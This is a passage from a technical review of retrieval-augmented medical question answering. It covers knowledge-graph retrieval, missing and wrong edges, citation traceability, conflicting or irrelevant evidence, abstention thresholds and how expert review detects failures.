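| Drug to protein | 1 | 76% | 37% | 92% |
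| Protein to disease | 1 | 57% | 40% | 97% |
| Disease to disease | 1 | 82% | 29% | 98% |
| Drug to disease, through a protein | 2 | 45% | 43% | 67% |
| Drug to a second disease, through a protein and a first disease | 3 | 47% | 45% | 59% |

Querying worked very well for direct neighbours but much less well for more distant connections. At two hops, the model recognised only 34% of true connections, although the overall score implies that it rejected every false one. When a query failed, the model often concluded that the connection did not exist. On a question about one patient's full list of drugs, a small model repeated the same truncated query for 15 rounds and never tried starting from the drugs.

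The fixed set of edges failed in the opposite way. It contained the right path for every two-hop question, but the model answered "yes" to 82% of them, including most of those whose correct answer was "no". Each row covers 100 questions from a single run, so small differences in the table mean little, but these gaps are large.

The linking entity in the middle of a path is often the hardest to find because it doesn't appear in the question. *Corpus-Guided Dual-Path Propagation for Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) examines LinearRAG, a system that spreads relevance scores outward from the entities in the question and drops entities that score too low. LinearRAG answered 65.3% of a set of medical questions correctly. It failed to retrieve the linking entity in 82.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 16.1% on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

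### When a trimmed list looks complete

Many systems limit how many edges reach the prompt, much as a text retriever returns only its top k passages. Du and colleagues tested the effect of this limit on 720 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given drug has a given side effect. Half of the relations were true according to PrimeKG. The model received at most 12 edges in one condition and the complete list for the relation in question in the other.

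| Evidence in the prompt | True relations recognised (sensitivity) | False relations rejected (specificity) | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 12 edges | 48.3% | 95.3% | 71.8% |
| Complete list | 91.1% | 91.4% | 91.3% |

The model missed about 186 of the 360 true relations with the trimmed list and about 32 with the complete list. The complete list also led it to accept about 14 more false relations. That is usually worthwhile for a safety check, since a false warning takes some of a doctor's time and a missed contraindication can injure a patient.

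According to the researchers, the model treated an omitted relation as absent. The median drug in PrimeKG has 43 side effects and the longest list has 338, so a list trimmed to 12 edges usually omits most of them. When the correct answer to a side-effect question was "yes", the trimmed list lacked the relevant effect 78% of the time. Accuracy on the side-effect questions was about 72% with no retrieval, 64% with the trimmed list and 98% with the complete one. The trimmed list lowered accuracy, presumably because the model answered "no" about side effects that it would otherwise have recalled from training.

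This explanation is an inference, because the experiment does not show the model's reasoning, but the failed queries in the two-hop test support it. When a text search misses a passage, the model sees passages on other subjects and may notice that something is missing. But when a graph search returns twelve items under the heading "side effects", they look like the whole list. Warning the model that the evidence might be incomplete recovered 14 points on one type of question and nothing on the others.

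The correct answers came from PrimeKG, so the complete list was always enough to answer the question. The 91% therefore measures how well the model read the graph, which may be wrong or incomplete. The main hospital-data experiments used one open model, Qwen3.5-35B, and a stronger model might be less likely to treat a short list as complete.

A better way to keep the prompt short is to select edges by type. For a question about contraindications, Du and colleagues retrieved every contraindication of the drug and ignored its other edges. On a separate set of patient questions, their prompts had a median of 1,206 tokens, compared with 8,157 for the best general search method, and led to slightly more accurate answers. The search retrieved the necessary path for all but 4 of the 1,199 questions whose answer was "yes", but the model still answered more than a third of those questions (446) incorrectly.

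Selecting edges by type requires knowing which relation the question is about. This is straightforward for "Is this drug safe for her?" but much harder for "What is wrong with this patient?", where any edge from any symptom might matter. In the same study, adding PrimeKG edges as general background did not improve predictions of death in intensive care.

### Tracing omissions in a guideline graph

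Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*, built a graph from Chinese diabetes guidelines and traced the omissions that remained in answers based on it. They used three language models to extract the triples and scored the quality of each one by how well its form fitted the graph's rules, how many models had extracted it, how many passages supported it and whether an expert had approved it.

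The software first searched the question for the names of graph entities, then tried approximate matches if it had found fewer than three. It collected all triples within two hops of the matched entities and gave the model the 15 with the highest scores, along with five guideline passages. Each triple's score was 0.4 times its quality plus 0.6 times its relevance, which depended on the confidence of the match between one of its entities and the question.

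On 301 questions with a known path in the graph, the share of answers that omitted required knowledge fell from 16.3% without retrieval to 5.3% with the full system, and the share that contradicted the guidelines fell from 16.3% to 2.7%. Without ranking by quality, 8.3% of answers omitted required knowledge. Two diabetes clinicians rated answers to 100 of the questions without knowing which system had produced them. The average rating was 4.21 out of 5 without retrieval, 4.68 with the full system, and 4.80 when the researchers supplied the required triples directly.

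Of the 16 remaining omissions, 15 arose during retrieval, typically because the question did not name the entity where the required path began or because entities with many edges crowded out an obscure one. In the other, the model received the right triple but left it out of its answer.

The scoring formula probably contributed. A triple that contains an exactly matched entity has a relevance of 1, so it scores at least 0.6. A triple two hops away contains no entity from the question, so its relevance is presumably 0 and it can score at most 0.4. If the named entity has 15 or more edges, its triples fill all 15 places and no second-hop triple can reach the model, however reliable it is. Developers of similar systems could fix this by reserving some of the places for more distant triples.

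*TRIAGE* (2026) suggests sorting failures before trying to repair them. Its categories follow the order of the search, from questions whose entities the software can't find in the graph to answers that don't use good evidence. Fixing a retrieval failure may only require a change of settings, whereas fixing an extraction failure can mean processing every document again.

Gaps in such graphs may still matter, even though 15 of 16 omissions came from retrieval. Hu and colleagues wrote the questions from paths that already existed in their graph, so the graph always contained the required triple. They acknowledge that gaps would probably matter more with questions from other sources. The same language model, GLM-4-Plus, helped extract the triples, wrote the answers and judged the omissions, which may have made the results look better than they were. The clinicians' ratings are a useful check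 on this, but they cover fewer questions.

### Missing and wrong edges

In *MissDiag*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how 13 systems perform when a knowledge graph is missing edges. They took 1,050 general-knowledge questions, each with a small graph of supporting facts, and deleted up to 30% of the edges without changing the question or the correct answer. They compared the systems by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of the correct answers a system finds with the share of its answers that are correct.

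Deleting edges close to the answer lowered every system's score by 10.3 to 21.3 points, compared with 1.9 to 12.1 points for deleting edges at random. Deleting edges around the entities named in the question made little difference to most systems and helped a few, probably by removing distractions. The number of missing edges is therefore a poor predictor of how much a system's score will fall.

Four language models that read the graph's edges directly lost an average of 26.7 points on small graphs and 7.4 on large ones when the edges near the answer were missing. Rare diseases usually have few edges, so this result suggests they would be more vulnerable to missing ones, although nobody ran the test on medical questions.

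Du and colleagues ran a similar test with patient data. The model had to choose which of five drugs had a particular link to the patient's condition. It was right 57.5% of the time with the full graph and 29.9% of the time when the researchers deleted the one edge that contained the answer, almost exactly the result without any graph. In the Alzheimer's study data, they deleted the edge containing the answer for 57 questions. The model never invented the missing edge, but it cited a different edge from the graph in 48 cases and cited nothing in the other nine.

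A model can also propose the missing edges, and software can check them against text before using them. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (Kang, Fu and Zhao, 2026) examined this idea with Freebase, a general-knowledge graph, and found that 76% to 96% of the correct proposed edges had no supporting passage in the text collection. Requiring textual support would therefore reject most of the correct edges. Medical graphs may do better because many of their facts come from published papers, but a fact about a rare disease may appear in only one report.

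Wrong edges cause a different problem, because the model tends to follow them. Du and colleagues compared PrimeKG's contraindications with prescriptions in 183,950 hospital admissions. Doctors consistently avoided the drug for 649 of the listed drug-condition pairs and consistently prescribed it for 1,817. Prescribing a drug despite a contraindication can be sensible, as with vancomycin, so the 1,817 are not all errors, but some clearly are. For example, PrimeKG lists the anticoagulant fondaparinux as contraindicated in heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, a dangerous reaction to another anticoagulant, although it is a standard treatment for that reaction. The model followed the two groups of edges about equally when answering questions about them.

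Graphs built automatically from text can contain many more errors. Hu and colleagues had experts label 1,888 triples that language models had extracted from a newer edition of the diabetes guidelines. Even among the triples that best fitted the graph's rules, only about 48% were correct, based on the experts' labels. In 57 of the 859 wrong triples, the model had dropped a condition, so advice for one stage of disease or one group of patients became advice for everyone. An automated check of a triple's form can't catch this, because "drug X treats disease Y" is well formed. The guideline passages that accompanied the triples could supply some of the lost conditions. According to one passage, certain drugs call for caution in patients with high uric acid but are contraindicated in gout.

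### Time and sources in six rare diseases

Most medical graphs also leave out when things happen. PrimeKG links the protein dystrophin to Duchenne muscular dystrophy, but it doesn't record that children typically have trouble rising from the floor at ages 3 to 5 and lose the ability to walk at about 9 to 13. Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, built a graph called HEG-TKG that includes such ages and gives a source for each edge. It covers six rare neuromuscular diseases in three pairs that doctors can confuse:

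- myasthenia gravis and Lambert-Eaton syndrome
- Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy
- Guillain-Barré syndrome and its chronic counterpart, CIDP

The graph has 6,316 edges from curated references and PubMed abstracts, and 1,280 of its entries record the timing of a disease stage. Each edge has a grade for how well it is supported. In the evidence retrieved for the study's 36 clinical scenarios, 89% of edges had the lowest grade, meaning that one language model had extracted the fact from one source.

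The researchers first checked the citations of five language models that had no retrieval. With ordinary prompts, four of them gave only two PubMed identifiers in total, both for unrelated papers. The researchers then instructed three models to cite an identifier for every claim. Claude Opus 4.6, which did best, gave 577 identifiers, of which 15.3% led to a relevant paper, 78.9% to a real paper in an unrelated field and 5.9% to no paper. The software judged relevance by looking for disease terms in paper titles, so it may have missed some relevant papers, but probably not hundreds.

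All 203 identifiers that HEG-TKG cited were relevant, which was largely to be expected because nearly all of them came from PubMed searches for these six diseases.

In the main comparison, GPT-4.1 answered the same scenarios with no retrieval, with text passages, or with edges from the graph. Three smaller language models then scored how verifiable each answer was from 1 to 5, first from the answers alone and again after receiving a report on which citations were real and relevant.

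| | No retrieval | Text passages | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected clinical features covered | 74% | 69% | 72% |
| Claims with a verifiable PubMed citation | 0% | 0% | 37% |
| Verifiability score from the answer alone | 4.34 | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Verifiability score after the citation report | 1.38 | 1.43 | 4.65 |

The judges' scores showed almost no difference until someone checked the citations for them. Before that, they had been scoring whether an answer looked well referenced. The judges were small models that could not look up papers, so the result may not apply to a judge that can search PubMed.

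Ahmed and colleagues conclude that traceable answers need the structure of a graph, not just access to the documents, but their comparison can't support this. The text passages came from largely the same sources as the graph, but the researchers removed the article identifiers before giving the passages to the model. The graph edges came with identifiers, and the prompt told the model to preserve them. A model can't cite an identifier it never received, so text retrieval's score of zero is at least partly a result of the design. Text retrieval can produce traceable citations, since only about 1% of GPT-4o's references were untraceable in the study by Kim and colleagues described earlier. The researchers also left the text search at standard settings, so it was not a strong baseline in other respects. A fair test would label each passage with its identifier and give both versions the same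 instructions about citing.

Calling every HEG-TKG answer fully verifiable is also an overstatement. Only 37% of claims had a citation beside them. To check the others, a doctor would have to look through the stored evidence, an average of 181 edges per scenario, and the model might have drawn the claim from its training instead. GPT-4.1 checked 200 claims against the abstracts they cited and judged that two abstracts contradicted the claim. The researchers report this as 99% agreement, but only 53% of the abstracts directly supported the claim. Most of the rest were on the right topic but did not state the claim.

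Three neurologists at one German hospital used a five-point scale to rate answers generated with the graph and answers generated without retrieval. They were not told which system wrote each answer, but the visible citations must have been a strong clue. All three rated the graph answers more verifiable, by 1.65, 0.67 and 1.30 points. The smallest gain came from a trainee, who marked answers down for citing facts that any specialist knows. Two of the three also rated the graph answers significantly more useful for making decisions. Differences in safety for non-specialists and in completeness were not significant. The neurologists never saw the answers based on text passages, so their ratings show that citations help but not that the citations need to come from a graph.

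The neurologists' ratings also cast doubt on one of the automated results. Software counted 577 statements with specific ages or durations in the graph answers and none in the answers without retrieval, but the neurologists rated the two sets similarly for precision about timing. The differences ranged from 0.17 to 0.57 points, and none was significant. The software looked for particular formats, so it probably missed times expressed in ordinary words.

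In a final test, the researchers inserted 15 false statements into the evidence from the graph. The model still gave the correct answer in 12 cases and gave a contradictory mixture in one. It repeated the false statement in the other two, both about treatment. One was that corticosteroids are contraindicated in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, when they are standard care. The other was that corticosteroids are the first choice for Guillain-Barré syndrome and that immunoglobulin, an established treatment, is ineffective. Ahmed and colleagues count all 15 errors as detectable because a doctor could trace each one to its cited source. But the doctor would have to open that source, and one who has never treated the disease would have little reason to suspect the advice.

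## What models do with irrelevant, conflicting or missing evidence

Most bad evidence is less obvious than the false statements Ahmed and colleagues planted. A model more often receives accurate passages about something else, conflicting passages, or relevant passages that don't contain the answer.

### Irrelevant passages

Retrievers select passages that resemble the question, so even the irrelevant ones are usually on the right topic. They may name the same drug or describe a similar patient, and they often contain the type of answer requested, such as a dose or a diagnosis. Developers usually instruct the model to base its answer on the passages, which encourages it to use any detail that fits the question. Kim and colleagues found that irrelevant passages are common.

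The harm was large in *Noise, Distraction, and Mitigation*, in which Rahat, Safowan and colleagues gave MMed-Llama-3-8B, a small medical model, 500 questions from PubMedQA, a set of research questions answered yes, no or maybe.

| Text given to the model | Correct | Outputs with no readable answer | Correct among readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 26.2% | 37% |
| The abstract that answers the question | 68.8% | 2.4% | 70% |
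| Eight retrieved abstracts | 17.6% | 59.6% | 44% |

The fall from 68.8% to 17.6% apparently shows the effect of replacing good evidence, not of adding distractors to it. Each PubMedQA question comes with its own abstract, but the library held 61,249 abstracts from a different part of the dataset, so it apparently did not contain the right abstract for any question.

Much of the collapse in accuracy also came from badly formatted outputs that could not be read as answers. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that unreadable outputs were counted as wrong. It shows that the readable answers were no less accurate with eight abstracts than with no text. Adding worked examples to the prompt, which showed the model how to reject misleading text and keep to the three permitted answers, raised accuracy with five abstracts from 20.8% to 59.6%. Even that is modest, because answering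 "yes" to every PubMedQA question would score about 55%.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on the same general-knowledge questions with different sets of five passages. Among the questions the models answered, 56.9% of answers matched the reference exactly when all five passages were the right ones, and 54.9% did when two were distractors. The loss was small, but the test was easy because most questions had only one or two right passages and Setiawan filled the remaining places with copies, so the models saw the answer several times.

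Adding more irrelevant documents can reduce accuracy much further. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues mixed in 20 unrelated documents, a 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 40 points. These controlled tests all used open models released in 2024 or early 2025, so they may overstate the effect on current models. However, GPT-5.4 also lost accuracy with conventional retrieval, so the problem persists.

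### Conflicting passages

Relevant passages can disagree because one is out of date or because the studies behind them enrolled different patients. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) matched questions from Australian medicine leaflets with PubMed abstracts from different years, and concluded that choosing passages by similarity is not enough to exclude outdated or contradictory evidence.

The main risk is that a model given two conflicting passages will follow one and leave the conflict out of its answer. It may even cite both passages.

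*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow accurate or inaccurate web pages when answering health questions. It used 920 pairs of pages on 81 yes-or-no questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. One page in each pair agrees with the scientific evidence and the other contradicts it. The questions and the assessments of the pages come from a series of research competitions on health misinformation. Each of the eight models answered with no page, with one page, and with both pages in either order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of them.

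| Model | No page | Correct page | Incorrect page | Both, correct first | Both, incorrect first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| Meditron3-8B (Llama with medical training) | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |

GPT-4o was 13 points less accurate when the incorrect page came first, although the evidence was identical. "No" was the correct answer in 73.5% of the pairs, so always answering "no" would have been more accurate than Llama in every column but the first.

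The table doesn't show how often an incorrect page led a model to abandon a correct answer. Of the questions that Llama had answered correctly without a page, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues found that it got 58.7% wrong after reading the incorrect page. The figure for Meditron3-8B was 31.9%. Medical training did not always help, since a Meditron model built on Qwen2.5-7B was misled by incorrect pages more often than Qwen2.5-7B itself. Some of these errors also occurred because the prompt told the models to answer from the text provided.

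*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested six open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on the same 920 pairs. Reversing the order of the two pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of the answers. Average accuracy was 82.5% with the correct page first, 71.4% with it second and 82.4% with no page. Confidence was a poor warning sign, because adding a correct page before an incorrect one made four of the six models more confident, although the two pages contradicted each other.

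Both studies allowed only "yes" or "no", so a model had no way to report the conflict. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) allowed free-text answers and instructed models to adopt two incompatible personas. The conflict was raised in some form in 96% of responses when the models were asked directly whether the personas fitted together, but half of the responses mentioned no tension when the models were simply doing a task. Conflicting instructions are different from conflicting studies, but the result suggests that a model can recognise a conflict and still leave it out of its answer.

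Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, found nearly the opposite problem. They gave eight models 3,602 questions, each with two to four PubMed abstracts, and sorted the questions by the state of the evidence. Some abstracts only seemed to conflict, because the studies had used different cells or patients. Others did disagree, and two reviewers confirmed which conclusion had better support, for example by preferring a randomised trial to preliminary work. The table shows how often each model's conclusion agreed with the reviewed one when the researchers told the model which kind of evidence it had.

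| Model | Findings agree | Apparent conflict | Real conflict | Abstracts do not answer the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.7% | 82.1% | 12.3% | 96.1% |
| MedGemma-27B | 85.6% | 80.8% | 10.6% | 53.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 96.4% | 92.6% | 19.1% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92.3% | 93.0% | 33.9% | 99.8% |

In 69% of the failures on real conflicts, the model did not commit to a conclusion. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the answer is for. For example, some rat studies report that the hormone ANP stimulates renin, while others report inhibition. The reviewed answer is inhibition, but a doctor might reasonably prefer to hear that the studies disagree. The two strongest models often failed by choosing a conclusion that one of the abstracts supported but the reviewers had not preferred, which accounted for 29% of GPT-6.1 Terra's failures and 42% of Gemini's. Both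 models might weigh evidence better in normal use, because the researchers ran GPT-6.1 Terra with its reasoning switched off and Gemini on its minimal setting.

The models also underestimated conflicts. When asked to classify the evidence, they labelled about 35% of real conflicts as only apparent and 30% of apparent conflicts as no conflict. Underestimating conflicts is probably the more serious error for a clinician, since it removes the warning that the evidence may disagree.

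For a well-known disagreement, a developer can decide in advance what the answer should contain. *ARCagent* (2026) describes a system for questions about ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome) with a register of known conflicts. NICE, which writes guidelines for England, and IQWiG, a German institute, reached different conclusions about graded exercise therapy from the same trial data. The system's answer should name both bodies and explain why their conclusions differ. An answer about pacing, which is not in dispute, should not mention a conflict.

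A register contains only the disagreements someone has entered, and many disagreements arise only in particular patients. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) reports a logical check of recommendations on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs also used for kidney disease. Only 37 pairs of recommendations contradicted each other outright, while 2,442 pairs conflicted because of the patient's other conditions. For example, if a patient has kidney disease and low blood pressure, one recommendation favours protecting the kidneys long term and another favours avoiding a further drop in pressure. Each passage is correct on its own, so a model that checks only for contradictory statements would miss the conflict.

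### Missing evidence

When the retrieved passages don't contain the answer, a model can answer from its training, draw more from a related passage than it supports, write the missing background itself, or abstain, either by declining to answer or by passing the case to a person.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that leading models of the time still answered 35% to 62% of general-knowledge questions correctly when the retrieved text was not enough to settle them. The researchers think most of these answers came from the models' training, though some questions had only two options, so the models could have guessed correctly. In a clinic, an answer from training would come without a source, like the painkiller dose in Apawti's example.

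Retrieval also makes models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that change is desirable, because the text often contained the answer. But when it didn't, the models frequently gave wrong answers instead of declining.

**Reading too much into a related passage.** *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) tests what models do when a passage names the disease family but not the disease, which should be common with rare diseases. For example, the question asks which disease lovastatin treats, and the answer is familial hyperlipidemia (an inherited form of high blood fats), but the passage mentions only hyperlipidemia. The researchers wrote 856 multiple-choice questions from PrimeKG, each with a "not enough information" option, and gave them to three models of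 7 to 8 billion parameters, along with a page about the drug.

After the researchers adjusted for how the models behaved with no page, the models abstained 13.8 points less often with a page that named the disease's family than with one that named neither the family nor the disease. When the page named the exact disease, 84% to 95% of the answers the models gave were correct, compared with 45% to 59% when it named only the family. The researchers then edited 130 pages that named the disease. Replacing the disease's name with its family's name led to 17.4 points less abstention than deleting the sentence that contained it, so the family name itself seems to have encouraged the models to guess.

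A larger model with 14 billion parameters did no better on these pages. Instructing the models to decline when a page named only a broad category raised abstention by 15 points on those pages, but also by 14 points on pages that named neither the category nor the answer and by 9 points on pages that contained the answer. The instruction made the models more cautious in general, but not much better at telling the pages apart.

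The multiple-choice format probably exaggerates the danger, because the family was never one of the options. In a check with 120 free-text questions, 17.5% to 45% of the answers based on family-only pages gave only the family name, which is correct but vague.

Rayeed and colleagues also tried to get from the disease family to the exact disease by looking up the family's members in a disease ontology, a structured catalogue of diseases. Given the right family, the list included the right disease 98.5% of the time, but Qwen2.5-7B picked a correct disease from the list only 35.9% of the time. A rule that ignored the drug and chose the disease with the most PubMed abstracts did better, at 46.8%. That rule would work badly for rare diseases, since it always chooses the best-studied member of the family.

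The gap-filling method in *From Retrieval to Generation*, described earlier, also selects the best mixture of retrieved and generated documents. Across five sets of medical questions and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, it improved accuracy by an average of 12.5% over ordinary medical RAG. This is a large gain, but it comes from benchmark questions, many of them from medical exams, whose answers a model is likely to have learned. The model that writes the answer may give generated background the same weight as retrieved passages, and a clinician who looks for the source won't find one. Developers who use this method should at least label the generated text and keep it out of the citations.

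**Abstaining.** Models can abstain reliably when the evidence clearly lacks the answer. In the table above, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini recognised nearly every case in which the abstracts did not answer the question, although MedGemma recognised only about half. Setiawan instructed small models to abstain if the passages were insufficient, and they answered at most 3% of questions when the passages lacked the answer. When Setiawan altered one passage to support a wrong answer, the models answered 41.6% of the questions, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. The instruction covered whether the passages were sufficient, not whether they were true, and nothing else in the prompt contradicted the altered passage, so a model could detect the error only from its own knowledge.

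Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested abstention on medical exam questions without retrieval. They used a language model to remove details essential to the answer, and in some versions added an option to abstain. Adding the option affected the models' uncertainty much more than removing the details did. Abstention therefore seems to depend heavily on whether the developer offers it, and less than one would hope on whether the question is answerable. Larger models and prompts for step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement.

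### Recognising thin evidence while the system runs

The simplest safeguard is to have the system decline or search again when even the best passage's retrieval score falls below a threshold. *Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) describes a more elaborate version that gives each query an "energy" score and declines high-energy queries or sends them to a person. Such scores are good at catching questions far from the library's subject, but weaker at catching related passages that don't answer the question. For example, a passage about hyperlipidemia closely matches a question about familial hyperlipidemia.

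A second model can judge whether the retrieved passages are sufficient. Joren and colleagues call context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, even an incorrect one. The judge therefore doesn't need to know the right answer, which would not be available in live use. With a single example in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. But a sufficient passage can still be wrong or out of date. Models also answer many questions correctly from training when the context is insufficient, and a system that always declined in such cases would lose those answers. The researchers therefore combined the judgement with the model's own confidence to decide when to answer. On most of their tests, the answers given were more accurate than with confidence alone, by up to about 10 points.

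Another approach is to ask the model more than once. Joren and colleagues sampled 20 answers from their open model for each question and then asked it five times whether an answer was right. A developer could also run the prompt a second time with the passages in reverse order, since Han and colleagues saw up to a quarter of answers change. The second run doubles the computation and catches only unstable answers. If every sample draws on the same misleading passage, they may all agree.

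Comparing the answer with one the model gives without any passages is a stronger check. When Setiawan made the system abstain if the two conflicted, the share of misleading questions it answered fell from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also rejected many correct answers. Retrieval is meant to correct outdated trained-in knowledge, but a clinical system using this check would abstain when the retrieved passages did so. When the library and the model are both out of date, the two answers agree and the outdated answer passes the check.

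Finally, a system can route questions by type before it searches. Zhang, Phan and colleagues sorted their 109 heart-failure questions into those the system should answer, those it should answer with advice to consult a professional, and those it should refuse, such as requests for specific drugs. Their classifier caught all 26 questions it should refuse, but it was only 65% accurate on the other two types. With only 26 questions, a perfect score is still compatible with a true miss rate of around 10%. This kind of routing also sorts questions by risk without checking whether the library can answer them.

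*Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that can answer in full, answer in part, report a conflict or abstain. A partial answer is useful when, for example, the evidence supports a drug but not a dose. Considering the question's intent worked better than using a single threshold for everything. However, none of the 319 questions in the main test called for abstention. The researchers tested abstention separately by removing the sources, which is the easiest kind of gap to detect.

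### Risk and coverage

A system that abstains is evaluated by its coverage and its risk. Coverage here is the share of questions it answers (not knowledge coverage or Coverage@k), and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Refusing more questions lowers coverage and usually lowers risk. A risk-coverage curve plots risk at every level of coverage, so a developer can see how risk changes as the system refuses more questions.

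Suppose a system answers ten questions and ranks its answers from most to least confident, and the answers ranked fifth, eighth and tenth are wrong.

| Answers given | Coverage | Wrong answers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| Top 5 | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| Top 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| Top 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| All 10 | 100% | 3 | 30% |

The curve does not rise smoothly, because a confident mistake raises the risk more when there are few other answers. Averaging the risk over all ten levels of coverage gives about 0.13, which approximates the area under the curve. A perfect ranking, with the three errors last, would score about 0.06, and a random one would average 0.30. The area therefore measures how well the confidence score separates good answers from bad ones.

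A model's confidence sometimes separates correct from incorrect answers no better than chance. When Han and colleagues gave models only an incorrect page, the most confident quarter of answers was on average 2.1 points less accurate than the full set. They then trained a detector to predict confidently wrong answers and combined it with the confidence score. The quarter of answers ranked highest by the combined score was 33.4 points more accurate than the quarter ranked highest by confidence alone.

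That improvement would be hard to reproduce in a hospital, because the researchers trained a separate detector for each evidence condition, and clinicians using a live system wouldn't know in advance whether a retrieved page was incorrect. When the researchers tried a detector across conditions, it did slightly worse than chance at picking out the wrong answers on incorrect pages. The 920 pairs also come from only 81 questions. If the same question appeared in both the training and test data, the detector could have learned which questions the models get wrong.

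### One threshold for common and rare cases

The same difficulty arises when a developer sets a threshold on common diseases and applies it to rare ones. The table shows how the threshold could fail in either direction, again with invented numbers for 100 questions per row.

| Questions | Answered | Wrong among those answered | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common diseases, used to set the threshold | 80 | 4 | 5% |
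| Rare diseases, scores too high | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| Rare diseases, scores too low | 10 | 1 | 10% |

Scores could be too high if the search returns well-matched passages about a more common disease with similar signs. The passages look sufficient, repeated samples agree, and the system answers with the wrong disease. The *CLADE* results suggest this, because confidence distinguished right from wrong answers less well when the page named only the family. Scores could be too low if the library has only one short case report, or if the case description is long and unusual, which lowers its similarity to every passage. The system then refuses nearly everything, including questions it would have answered correctly. In the last row, it might have answered half of the 90 refused questions correctly.

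The overall figures would hardly reveal either problem. If 2% of 10,000 questions concern rare diseases and the scores are too high, the system answers 7,840 questions about common diseases, with 392 errors, and 120 about rare ones, with 48 errors. The overall error rate is 5.5%, barely above the developer's 5% target.

A statistical guarantee does not remove the problem. Machcha and colleagues use conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, here 90%. The method uses a sample of questions to set the cutoff for including an answer, and the guarantee is an average over questions like those. If rare diseases made up 2% of the questions, the sets could miss the correct answer for all of them and still meet the 90% rate by containing it for 92% of the others.

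A separate threshold for rare diseases would be better, but setting one takes data. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 5%, a developer needs about 60 answered cases with no errors. To get 60 answers, a system that answers 60% of rare cases would need about 100 cases, and one that answers 10% would need about 600. Few hospitals could collect that many for one rare disease. They could pool many rare diseases, but the pooled threshold could then be wrong for any one of them, just as the common one was.

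## How expert review detects failures

A 5% error target is of little use unless reviewers can recognise the errors. The failures they can find depend on what they are given. They may see only the answer, or they may also see a second answer written without retrieval, the cited sources, the retrieved passages, or a list of facts that the answer should contain.

### What each kind of review can see

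In the simplest design, doctors rate the final answer. For *Medical QA dialogue datasets in RAG systems performance evaluation and ChatGPT optimization* (2025), Muhetaer, Yusupu and colleagues built a library from Chinese online consultations about cancer. Three medical experts rated answers with retrieval higher than ChatGPT's unaided answers for readability, accuracy and authenticity. Such ratings show whether doctors accept the answers, but not which step caused a poor one.

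Without the model's unaided answers for comparison, high marks might only have reflected what it already knew. Even with that baseline, an apparent gain from retrieval can come from a different prompt or answer format, so a fair comparison changes only the retrieval and hides from reviewers which answers used it. Hiding this is difficult. Even after Vollmer and colleagues removed the citations, their surgeons guessed correctly almost every time. Reviewers also cannot check citations that have been removed, so a blinded comparison and a citation check need separate sessions.

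Comparisons also need more answers than most teams collect. Kim and colleagues found that retrieval lowered GPT-4o's share of factual answers from 68% to 62%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of that size, reviewers would need about 1,000 answers with retrieval and 1,000 without if the two sets covered different questions. Using the same questions for both reduces the number, but the clinician comparisons described so far used only 36 to 200.

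Checking each claim against its source finds invented citations and claims that the cited text does not support, but it does not establish whether a claim is true. GPT-4o's advice that 400 mg was the safest amount of Advil came from real studies that used 400 mg, so a reviewer who checked only for the number might have passed it. A correct statement that came from the model's training rather than the source would fail the same check. Reviewers should therefore record both whether the source supports each claim and whether the claim is true.

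Judging the retrieved passages is the most laborious form of expert review. For a question with 10 must-have statements and 16 passages, a reviewer makes 160 comparisons, and Kim and colleagues' 80,482 judgements covered only 200 questions. But it reveals cases where the search failed and the answer was still correct. The model may have supplied the missing fact from its training, and the same search could fail on a question where the model can't supply the fact.

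Finally, reviewers can work out the cause of each known failure, as physicians have done with 216 diagnostic failures. Developers can use these causes to decide what to repair first. This method can't measure the failure rate, because the sample contains only failures, and it misses failures that nobody noticed.

| What the reviewer examines | What this can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
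| The final answer | Statements the reviewer knows to be false or dangerous | Omissions, and the cause of any error |
| The answer beside one written without retrieval | Whether retrieval helped or harmed overall | Errors that both answers share |
| Each claim beside its source | Invented citations and unsupported claims | Omissions, and sources that are wrong or out of date |
| Retrieved passages beside a list of required facts | Failed searches, even behind correct answers | What the model did with the passages |
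| Known failures, with a record of each step | The step that went wrong | Unnoticed failures, and how often failures occur |

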